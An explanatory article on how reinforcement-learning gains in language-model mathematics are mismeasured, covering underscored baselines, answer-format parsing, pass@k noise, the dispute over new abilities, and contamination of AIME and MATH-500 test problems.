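If a token limit or a strict parser lowers the starting model's score, training can recover the lost points without making the model better at mathematics. A trained model also looks better if it gets eight attempts at each problem and the starting model gets one. In both cases, the reported gain comes from how the models were compared, not from the training method.

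### An audit of seven papers

In 2025 several groups reported large gains in mathematics from RL that used little information about the right answers. One group trained on a single problem, and others rewarded a model for its own confidence. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) audited seven widely shared papers of this kind in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before RL with the score in either the official releases of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, or Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardized evaluations. Where a paper described its settings, they also tried to guess what had gone wrong.

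They found that most of the papers had scored their starting models far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model. The table lists the papers and the suspected faults as summarized by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*

| Audited paper | What training rewarded or used | Suspected fault in the starting score |
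|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards* | Several rewards, some unrelated to correctness | Far below standardized scores |
| *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* | The model's confidence | Answers in a format the parser missed |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* | One problem | Unsuitable temperature, unequal test procedures |
| *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* | The model's certainty | No worked examples in the prompt, poor answer format |
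| *Reinforcing General Reasoners without Verifiers* | The probability of the reference answer | Temperature zero, against the developer's advice |
| *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization* | Low uncertainty in the output | Temperature too low |
| *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* | Agreement among the model's own answers | Different test settings |

According to the same summary, the trained model in the second paper scored below its starting model when the starting model used the usual boxed format. In the fourth paper, the trained model did not beat the starting model's official score with worked examples in the prompt.

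The clearest numbers concern *Spurious Rewards*. A Graphcore Research review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives the paper's MATH-500 score for the starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the standardized evaluation. Two other RL papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, support the higher figure, reporting 64.8% and 63.6% for the same model. *Spurious Rewards* reports a gain of 28.8 points from training with rewards for correct answers, which implies a final score of 78.2%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain is 13.9 points.

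The audit's main weakness is that this subtraction mixes two test setups, because Chandak and colleagues did not retest the trained models. A better prompt or parser might have raised the trained model's score too, and if it added 15 points to both models, the original gain would be correct. The audit therefore shows that most of these papers gave too little evidence for their gains, not that the gains are false. The cases where the trained model scored below the starting model are more damaging, because there a change of settings alone raised the score more than training did.

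The compared scores also sometimes come from different kinds of prompts. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave the models only the problem and simple instructions, while Qwen's official scores come from "few-shot" prompts, which include a few solved examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model without examples to a starting model with them is not fully fair. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which take no effort to add. That seems reasonable for claims about reasoning, but less so for claims about how well the model works with a plain prompt.

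The Spurious Rewards team, one of those audited, published a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that makes it harder to say what the correct baseline is. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, almost exactly the disputed difference. Meaningless filler text in the prompt raised its MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt and beat every established prompt the team tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The team maintains that its training results hold across several prompts. If so, the choice of prompt can't explain all of the gain from training. But the follow-up also supports the auditors' argument, since a model that gains 19 points from filler text had abilities that the default prompt did not bring out.

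### Learning the format or learning to reason

A base model has learned to continue text plausibly, not necessarily to answer correctly. *Position* (2025), a critique of reasoning tests for base models, describes a model that writes a wrong answer and then explains, as a textbook might, why it is wrong. A parser that takes the first answer marks the response as an error in reasoning.

Suppose a base model puts its answer in a box on 60% of attempts, and half of the boxed answers are right. It scores 30%, because answers outside a box count as wrong. If training raises the share of boxed answers to 98% and half of them are still right, the score rises 19 points to 49%, even though the model is no better at mathematics.

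*Spurious Rewards* includes a control for the effect of format. In one version of the training, the model was rewarded for using the required format, whether or not its answer was right, and it gained 16.4 points on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers gained 28.8 points, which is 12.4 more. Measured from the standardized baseline instead, the gain from rewarding correct answers is 13.9 points, close to that 12.4-point difference. The model trained only on format reached 65.8%, hardly above the standardized baseline of 64.3%. Both calculations suggest that a little over half of the reported gain came from format, or from something just as easy to fix with a prompt. The rest looks like a real improvement. The split is approximate, because training on format may also have changed how the model reasons.

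Better elicitation, meaning getting a model to use abilities it already has, is still useful. Someone who asks one question wants a readable answer on the first try, without adding solved examples to every prompt. The auditors object to calling better elicitation new reasoning ability.

Format learning matters less when ranking one algorithm against another. If GRPO and another method both start from the same badly scored model and both learn to box their answers, the low starting score exaggerates both gains equally and doesn't affect the difference between them. The ranking can still be wrong if one run stops before it has learned the format, or if one method has an extra format reward. When a paper compares its new method only with the starting model, the exaggeration remains in the reported gain.

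### The same answers under three metrics

Unequal numbers of attempts can produce even larger false gains. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring practice of reporting pass@k for the trained model but using a much smaller k, such as 1 or 5, for the base model.

Suppose two models each answer four problems eight times. Majority voting takes a model's most common answer to each problem as its final one.

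| Problem | Model A, right answers | Model A, most common answer | Model B, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 8, wrong answers all different | Right | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 3 of 8, wrong answers all different | Right | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | 2 of 8, wrong answers all different | Right | 0 of 8 |
| 4 | 1 of 8, one wrong answer appears 4 times | Wrong | 0 of 8 |

| | avg@8 | Majority vote | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
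| Model A | 28% | 75% | 100% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model B leads by 22 points on avg@8 but trails by 25 on majority vote and by 50 on pass@8. All three scores are valid, but they suit different uses. Majority voting requires generating eight answers but needs no answer key, while pass@8 is of practical use only to someone who can recognize the right answer among the eight. Comparing model A's pass@8 with its avg@8 would show a "gain" of 72 points without any training.

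Tu and colleagues also list cases where one paper reports avg@64 and another avg@32. That mismatch is much less serious because both averages estimate pass@1. They differ in precision, but neither favors a model.

The choice of metric can change a ranking of algorithms. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reports both avg@32 and pass@32 for E³RL, a method in which the model erases and rewrites uncertain parts of its solution, and for four other methods. With a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, DAPO has the lowest avg@32 of the five trained models, at 35.9%, but the highest pass@32, at 83.3%. E³RL has the highest avg@32, at 43.3%, but its pass@32 is 76.7%, two problems behind DAPO. On AIME 2024, E³RL and three of the other methods have the same pass@32, 25 problems out of 30, while their avg@32 ranges from 44.2% to 50.6%.

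### Why pass@k is noisy on a small contest

A lead of two problems is small, given that *Stepwise Think-Critique* reports a standard deviation of 5.5 points for pass@8 on AIME 2024 and 2.0 points for the average score of the same answers.

If a model solves a problem with probability x on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

q = 1 − (1 − x)^k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability x, the problem contributes a variance of x(1 − x)/k to avg@k, because the k answers partly average out. Pass@k records only whether at least one of the k answers is correct. If the probability of that is q, the variance is q(1 − q), which is largest when q is 50%. With eight attempts, that happens when x is about 8%. Such a problem adds almost nothing to the average, but it has an even chance of adding 3.3 points to pass@8. Eleven such problems out of 30 would produce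 a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

The same work provides an example of this risk. The researchers tested one trained model with two prompts, one asking it to criticize each step and the other asking only for the reasoning. Both prompts averaged 27.9% on AIME 2024, but their pass@8 scores were 56.7% and 63.3%. That gap is two problems, which is less than one standard deviation of the difference between two such scores. If these had been two training methods, a results table would probably have marked the second as better.

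Drawing more than k answers reduces the noise. From N answers of which c are right, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the N are all wrong. With 8 right answers out of 128, the estimated pass@8 is 41%, whereas a single batch of eight answers would count as either 0 or 1. When k equals N, though, the formula also gives 0 or 1. The right-hand end of a pass@k curve, where researchers look for the limits of a model's ability, is therefore its noisiest part.

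At very large k, one correct answer among thousands can decide a ranking. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared DAPO with supervised training on worked solutions, using the same starting model and data set. On AIME 2024, both models solved 19 problems with 128 attempts per problem. With 256, the DAPO model solved 20 and the other model still solved 19. In a comparison with 4,096 attempts per problem, a 14-billion-parameter base model solved 29 problems and its RL-trained version solved 28. With 8,192 attempts, a model has an even chance of solving a problem at least once if it solves that problem about once in 12,000 tries on average.

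Guessing also becomes a serious concern when models get many attempts. A program that picks AIME answers at random is right once in a thousand tries on average. With 1,024 tries per problem, it would solve 64% of the problems on average, and with 8,192 it would solve more than 99.9%. Guessing helps language models less because they guess less evenly and repeat many of their wrong answers, but a high pass@8192 on AIME is still not evidence of reasoning by itself.

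### The dispute over new abilities

Despite these weaknesses, pass@k is central to an argument about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They reasoned that a model with new abilities should stay ahead of its base model however many attempts both get.

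They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on six mathematics test sets, and made similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

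Low baselines can't explain this crossover. Yue and colleagues gave the base models the same prompt as the trained models, with no worked examples, although the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers. This probably exaggerated the trained models' lead at one attempt and made it harder for the base models to catch up over more attempts.

They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. On AIME 2024, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had seven such problems, and at least one solution was sound for five of the six they could judge. The trained model had at least one sound solution for four out of six. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most of the base model's rare successes were not guesses. The trained model might also have fallen behind because its answers were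 less varied. Raising its temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it still trailed the base model.

The test can also detect new abilities. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above its base model along the whole curve, as one would expect if it had learned something from R1.

A curve that stops at too few attempts may miss the crossover. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that RL-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead up to 16 attempts, and interprets this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank. The base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so 16 attempts are too few to show whether the larger models' lead would last.

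The main counterexample is ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL for an unusually long time. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from a reference model, which its developers replaced from time to time. According to Tu and colleagues' summary of the ProRL paper, the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model did not, mostly on tasks where the base model was weak.

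*The Invisible Leash?*, which shares four of ProRL's eight authors, tests this claim. Instead of comparing overall scores, Wu and colleagues counted the problems that only ProRL or only its base model solved. With 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem, ProRL alone solved 5 and the base model alone solved 56. A split that uneven would be practically impossible if the two models had equal coverage.

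Most of this evidence comes from the larger test sets, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, which account for 48 of the 56 losses. On AIME 2024, ProRL lost three problems and gained none, which would happen one time in eight if losses and gains were equally likely. On AIME 2025, it lost four and gained two. The AIME results alone do not establish which model covers more problems.

Some of the 48 losses may not reflect lost reasoning ability. Wu and colleagues note that the checker sometimes accepts an answer without sound reasoning, and that even rare false acceptances matter when a model has thousands of attempts. They also found that ProRL's final answers varied much less than its base model's, so the base model may have had more chances to reach a correct answer by luck.

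Results were more mixed on puzzles outside mathematics. Wu and colleagues used Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles, and first had to repair the format of the base model's answers. ProRL had learned the expected format by training on these puzzles, but the base model would write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the checker accepted only the part after the equals sign, or put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. After the repairs, ProRL solved 96% of hard graph-coloring puzzles on a single attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. RL therefore seems to extend what a model can do in practice on some tasks,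 though it improves reliability much more often.

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning, or "chain of thought", are valid. Tu and colleagues report that this metric often shows larger gains from RL than pass@k does. Lucky guesses could explain the difference if they account for some of the base models' successes at large k. That explanation fits less well with the hand-checked AIME problems, where the base model's solutions held up at least as well as the trained model's. Hand-checking thousands of solutions is impractical, and an automatic judge that occasionally accepts bad reasoning has more chances to do so as k grows, just as an answer checker has more chances to accept a lucky guess. Tu and colleagues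 also caution that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "new" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so any base model would eventually solve every problem if allowed unlimited attempts. Whether an ability is new therefore depends on how many attempts one allows. If RL raises a problem's success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two, a user will call that a new ability, while someone with enough computing power could say the base model already had it.

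A smaller experiment by Yue and colleagues may be the most relevant result for ranking RL methods. They trained models with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, in the same software and tested them on 821 held-out competition problems. For each algorithm, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, and the results ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points. Because the base model's score is the same in every case, the algorithms' pass@1 scores differed by at most 1.3 points. If training runs vary by 0.7 points, as Yeo and colleagues' experiments suggest, the highest and lowest scores from six equally good algorithms would differ by 1.8 points on average.

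## Test problems in the training data

Yue and colleagues kept the 821 problems in that comparison out of their RL training data, but a model may have been trained on a test problem before RL begins. Models are first trained on huge amounts of web text, and often on worked solutions after that. If a test problem is in the data at any stage, the model can reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem.

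### How contest problems reach a model

Test problems probably enter the training data mainly through the web. People post AIME problems with full solutions soon after each contest. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point to GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. The Qwen models were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, and filtering out every copy at that scale is very hard.

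Developers also build RL training sets from old contests, because these come with answers that a program can check. The DAPO training set, for example, overlaps with AIME. Wu and colleagues took their AIME and AMC test problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of 860,000 competition problems and solutions that other groups use for training.

Even a new contest may repeat old ideas. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on new contests as soon as they take place. They used an AI research tool to search for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found close matches online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one HMMT problem. For instance, the first AIME problem involves finding the number bases in which 17 divides 97, which means finding each b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7. Someone had already asked that question on Quora.

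Test problems are hardest to trace in training data when a model has rewritten them. A developer may have a model rephrase contest problems or change their numbers, then train on the results, which a search for the original wording would miss. Balunovic and colleagues note that altered problems still rely on the same reasoning patterns, so training on them can help a model solve the originals.

### How leaks can change a ranking

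Leaked test problems can change the ranking of two methods that start from the same checkpoint, unless the leak raises both scores equally. One method may strengthen the model's recall of those problems more than the other. Suppose the starting model has seen eight of 30 problems and solves those on 50% of attempts and the other 22 on 20%, for a score of 28%. Method A only makes recall more reliable, which raises the success rate on the leaked problems to 95% and the score to 40.0%. Method B raises the rate to 60% on the leaked problems and 28% on the others, for a score of 36.5%. Method A ranks higher, although only method B improved the model on new problems.

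In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately leaked test problems. They trained two models on worked solutions from a stronger model, with and without half the problems from six test sets, then applied GRPO using clean problems. The table gives the average score on the six sets.

| Starting model | Leaked problems in the worked solutions | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Apparent effect of GRPO |
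|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 38.4 | 40.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 47.2 | 45.5 | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 40.7 | 41.7 | +1.0 |

With the leak, GRPO seems to harm the Qwen model and to help the Llama model half as much as it does without the leak. Differences of one or two points could come from training variation, but the leak added 7 to 9 points, far more than GRPO did.

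Leaking the problems only during GRPO had no consistent effect. Compared with GRPO on clean problems, it lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.8 points and raised the Llama model's by 2.2. GRPO scores each of the model's answers but never shows it a solution, so a short run may not teach it much about any one problem. Overlaps like the one with DAPO's training set may therefore do less damage than solutions on the web, although long RL runs repeat each problem many times.

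The same leak can also raise different models' scores by different amounts. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and trained them further on only the leaked half, with worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose by 11.8 points, from 48.4% to 60.1%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose by only 2.7, from 54.4% to 57.1%. The Llama model had trailed by six points before this training and led by three afterward. Subtracting the same amount from both scores therefore wouldn't correct the ranking. The experiment compares two starting models rather than two RL algorithms, so it doesn't show how often leaks change the ranking of algorithms.

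### Completing a problem from its opening

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so they look for traces of it in the model's output. Wu and colleagues designed a probe for this while trying to explain why Qwen models improved even when trained with random rewards. It has four steps:

1. Cut each problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text.
2. Give the model only this opening, without a chat template, and let it continue with greedy decoding.
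3. Compare the continuation with the missing text. The exact-match score is the share of problems whose missing text the model reproduces exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation contains the correct final answer. The share of problems for which it does is the answer accuracy.

One AIME 2024 problem asks how many triples of nonnegative integers satisfy two equations. Given only the text before the equations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced both of them, including the totals 300 and 6,000,000, and then gave the right answer, 601. Those totals can't be deduced from the text it was given, however skilled the solver. The model also wrote a Python program and its supposed output, though it could not run code.

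The table shows the results, in percent, when the models saw the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a set of 100 problems released in May 2025.

| Test set | Exact match, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Exact match, Llama-3.1-8B | Answer accuracy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Answer accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 53.6 | 2.4 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 0 | 43.4 | 1.2 |
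| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| LiveMathBench | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The Qwen model came out in 2024, before AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench existed. It completes many older problems and none from these two newer sets, which is what memorization would produce. The evidence from AIME alone is weaker, because the 20% it completed amounts to only six problems. If both years' problems were equally easy to complete, a split of six to none in either direction would happen by chance about 2.4% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the MATH-500 and AMC results.

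Models can guess the endings of some problems without having memorized them. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama-3.1-8B completed 13.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 10.0% of the AIME 2025 problems. It came out before AIME 2025, so it can hardly have memorized the three endings it completed from that contest. AIME problems often close with a stock request, such as to find m + n for a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and little else may be missing by that point. The Qwen model completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems at this length, so guessing could explain a score of 10 to 17%. Its 56.7% on AIME 2024 is far above that range. Guessing stops working on AIME when models see only 60% of the text, so the shorter openings give clearer evidence of memorization.

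Qwen2.5-Math-7B stands out less in answer accuracy than the table suggests. Under these test conditions, Llama-3.1-8B answers only 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly even when it sees the full text, so its 2.4% from partial text can't show whether it memorized them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison. It scores 43.6% with the full text and 15.0% with 60% of it, keeping about a third of its score. Some of those correct answers must be guesses from context, since MATH-500 answers are often small numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still stands out because it keeps about three quarters of its score, going from 72.2% to 53.6%.

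The AIME 2024 results with 16 sampled answers per problem may be the most worrying for work on RL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% when given the full problems and 14.2% when given only the first 40% of each. On AIME 2025, the same truncation reduced its average from 6.9% to zero. The model can therefore get most of its AIME 2024 score without seeing most of each question. When RL raises that score, some of the gain may come from more reliable recall.

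### The probe on newer models

Tu and colleagues repeated the probe with more models, including the Qwen3 series. When shown only 80% of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58.2% of MATH-500 problems but none from AIME 2025. When shown 60%, it completed the text of 40.0% of AIME 2024 problems exactly, but again none from AIME 2025.

Recall grew with model size. At 60% of the text, the exact-match scores on AIME 2024 were

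- 0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters
- 6.7% for 1.7 billion
- 30.0% for 4 billion
- 33.3% for 8 billion
- 40.0% for 14 billion.

When a method is tested on models of several sizes, the amount of contamination may therefore differ between them. RL experiments often start from the 4-billion-parameter model, as in Zhang and colleagues' work on the first word of an answer.

The two groups' numbers don't agree closely. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 60%, Tu and colleagues report exact matches of 41.2% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on AIME 2024, while Wu and colleagues report 54.6% and 20.0%. Small differences in where the text was cut or what counted as an exact match seem a likelier cause than hardware, which also affects greedy decoding somewhat. The pattern across test sets matters more than any single percentage, and it is the same in both.

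A general ability to complete text can't explain the Qwen models' results on older mathematics problems. Tu and colleagues tested this ability with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions outside mathematics, and the Qwen models had no advantage over a Llama model. When given 80% of the text of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of the questions, Qwen3-14B-Base 19.4% and the Llama model 19.9%. As Tu and colleagues acknowledge, contest problems are more formulaic than factual questions and may be easier to complete. AIME 2025 is the better control in this respect, because its problems have the same style as those from 2024.

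Both groups tested Qwen's own models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model in the ConSPO table and many similar tables, is derived from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math. It may retain some of the same memorized test problems, though perhaps fewer than the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Comparing old contests with new ones

Balunovic and colleagues looked for contamination by plotting each model's score on AIME 2024 against its score on AIME 2025. A model that had memorized some of the 2024 problems should have an unusually high 2024 score relative to its 2025 score.

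An easier contest in 2024 would also produce higher scores, so the comparison uses human contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. If the top tenth of contestants scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% on the 2025 contest would be expected to score about 60% on the 2024 one. Many models exceeded their expected scores on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, did so by about 40. The discrepancies were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest.

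The adjustment removes differences in difficulty for people, but a contest that is equally hard for people can still be easier for models. Averaged over all the models and contests in MathArena, accuracy was 68.6% in number theory and 48.8% in combinatorics. If the 2024 contest had contained three more number theory problems and three fewer combinatorics problems, the average model would have gained about 2 points. A shift in topics could therefore explain a small part of the discrepancy. Other differences, such as how much routine calculation helps solve the problems, are harder to rule out.

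Chance also matters more here than one might expect from the number of models. The difference between two years' contest scores has a standard error of 7.5 to 9 points, so an excess of 10 to 20 points is between one and three standard errors. Testing dozens of models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all answered the same 60 problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, most models would score above the line.

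Differences between models are more convincing evidence of contamination. A set of problems that happens to suit models should help similar models by similar amounts, so it can't easily explain why QwQ-32B-Preview gained 20 or 30 points more than the others. For the other models, the score comparison is suggestive, and the probe strengthens it by finding memorized text from AIME 2024 in several Qwen models. Favorable problems could raise a model's score without contamination, but they wouldn't enable it to write out the missing half of a problem.

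Balunovic and colleagues consider the eight close matches for AIME 2025 a smaller concern because they are mostly easier problems and don't affect the overall results. That is reasonable for strong models, which solve the easy problems anyway, but less reassuring for small ones. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME 2025, equivalent to solving six of the 30 problems, probably mostly easy ones. If remembering the matched problems raised its success rate on each of the eight by 25 percentage points, its overall score would rise by 6.7 points, more than the usual gap between RL methods.

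### How RL hides the evidence

Tu and colleagues describe the probe as precise but not exhaustive: a high score is strong evidence of a leak, but a low score does not rule one out. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that missed leaks are a severe problem for reasoning models. They had leaked half of each test set themselves, so they could check whether ten published detection methods told the leaked problems from the others. They measured this by the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen leaked problem as more likely to be leaked than a randomly chosen unseen one. A detector no better than chance gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

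Some detectors worked just after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on the leaked solutions. The best, LiRA, averaged 89% over the six test sets, but it requires data similar to the model's training data, which outsiders seldom have. A simpler detector, which measures the probability the model assigns to its own answers, averaged about 75%. After GRPO on clean problems, LiRA fell to 80% and the simpler detector to 61%. After 156 steps of GRPO, the simpler detector was close to chance. The leak still helped the model, which scored about five points higher than the model that was never trained on the leaked problems.

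Wang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the clipping in GRPO's updates. Many detectors rely on the model being more confident about problems it has trained on. According to their analysis, clipped updates raise the model's confidence in correct answers more on unseen problems than on leaked ones, which closes the gap in confidence. In an experiment that supports this, GRPO lowered the simpler detector's AUROC by 14 points with clipping and by 2 without it. Most variants of GRPO keep some form of clipping, so the training that RLVR papers study may erase signs of earlier contamination.

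Detection was even harder when finished reasoning models received a final round of training on the leaked solutions. Across four such models, LiRA's averages ranged from 52% to 66%. A verbatim-completion detector that Wang and colleagues credit to Wu's group ranged from 50% to 57%. The models had also become more confident about the unseen half of each test set, so they had apparently learned something general as well as memorizing. Part of the Llama model's 11.8-point rise may therefore be real improvement on problems of this kind.

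A contest of 30 problems also provides little data for judging a detector of leaked problems. With 15 leaked problems and 15 unseen ones, the AUROC of a detector that is no better than chance has a standard error of about 11 points. Such a detector will therefore sometimes look good by luck, and a mediocre one will often look useless.

Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B-Base could complete a third of the AIME 2024 problems when given 60% of the text, while Qwen3-14B, the finished model made from it, completed none. The later training probably changed how the model responds to an unfinished question without removing what it had learned. A score of zero from a finished model therefore doesn't rule out a leak, and it is safer to probe the base model if the developer has released it.

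A negative result shows only that this model, prompted in this way, doesn't reproduce the missing text. The model may still have trained on a paraphrase, a close match from an older contest, or worked solutions to the same problem. If the probability of a leak is 50% before the probe, and the probe detects 30% of leaks with no false positives, a negative result lowers that probability only to 41%.

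### Whether AIME 2025 and 2026 are still clean

Contest dates are better evidence than probes of whether a model has seen the problems, since a model can't have memorized a contest newer than its training data. AIME takes place around February each year. The probe results of zero for AIME 2025 come from models released in 2024 and the first half of 2025, and can't be assumed to hold for models with newer training data.

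Contest problems can leak into training data within months. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, released about seven months after AIME 2024, could complete six of that contest's problems when given 60% of their text. Judging by this case, AIME 2025 is probably contaminated for models pretrained in 2026, because solutions had been online for a year or more. AIME 2026 could already be in the training data of models released in the second half of 2026. Testing these newer models directly would give better evidence than this analogy, but a negative result would not rule out contamination.

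Many RLVR papers from 2026 still start from older checkpoints. Qwen2.5-Math, the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and the first Qwen3 models were all released by the spring of 2025, so their original training data can't have included the text of AIME 2026. The text can still enter through the RL training set, which the experimenters may have assembled later or expanded with problems from a newer model. Whether a trained model could have seen the contest therefore depends on the date of the most recent data used at any stage, which readers can't determine from the name of the starting model alone.

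## Random rewards that appeared to teach mathematics

Leaked problems, a low baseline and reliance on one model family can all affect the same result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, assigning every reward by coin flip. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. A coin flip contains no information about mathematics, so something else in the experiment must have produced the gain.

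### Five rewards, one training procedure

Each training step took 64 problems from DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with answers, and sampled 16 answers to each. GRPO used the resulting 1,024 answers for eight successive updates. Training lasted 300 steps, and only the reward differed between runs. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
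|---|---|---|
| True | its final answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches that most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip says so | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts something in a box | 13.8 |

Versions of the paper differ slightly, and Chandak and colleagues quote earlier figures of 24.6 for incorrect answers and 16.4 for format.

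GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it penalizes answers as much as it rewards them. With coin-flip rewards, the penalized answers were right just as often as the rewarded ones. The coin flips therefore didn't work because most of the rewarded answers happened to be right. Random rewards also worked when each answer had only a 0.001 probability of being rewarded. At that rate, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains any reward, and the others provide no training signal.

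On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the four substitute rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and true rewards did clearly better. Llama models and OLMo 2, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse, but true rewards improved OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

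Researchers who tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 could have presented the coin flip as a new training method with a gain of 21 points.

### How clipping could turn noise into a direction

Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping rule caused the apparent gains. When the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one is outside set limits, here 0.8 and 1.2, the rule removes that token's contribution to an update if it would move the ratio further out. This can happen after the first of the eight updates, because the model then differs from the version that generated the answers.

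With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average while the ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes when the ratio is above 1.2 and the downward pushes when it is below 0.8, so only pushes back toward that range remain.

The effect differs between likely and unlikely tokens because the limits are ratios. A token with an old probability of 85% would reach the upper limit at 102%, which is impossible, so the one-sided downward push never affects it. A token that starts at 2% is subject to the push once it reaches 2.4%. Over many steps, tokens that were already likely could therefore become more likely, while rare tokens stay rare.

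This helps only if the confident choices are good ones. Unusually, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the two success rates had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

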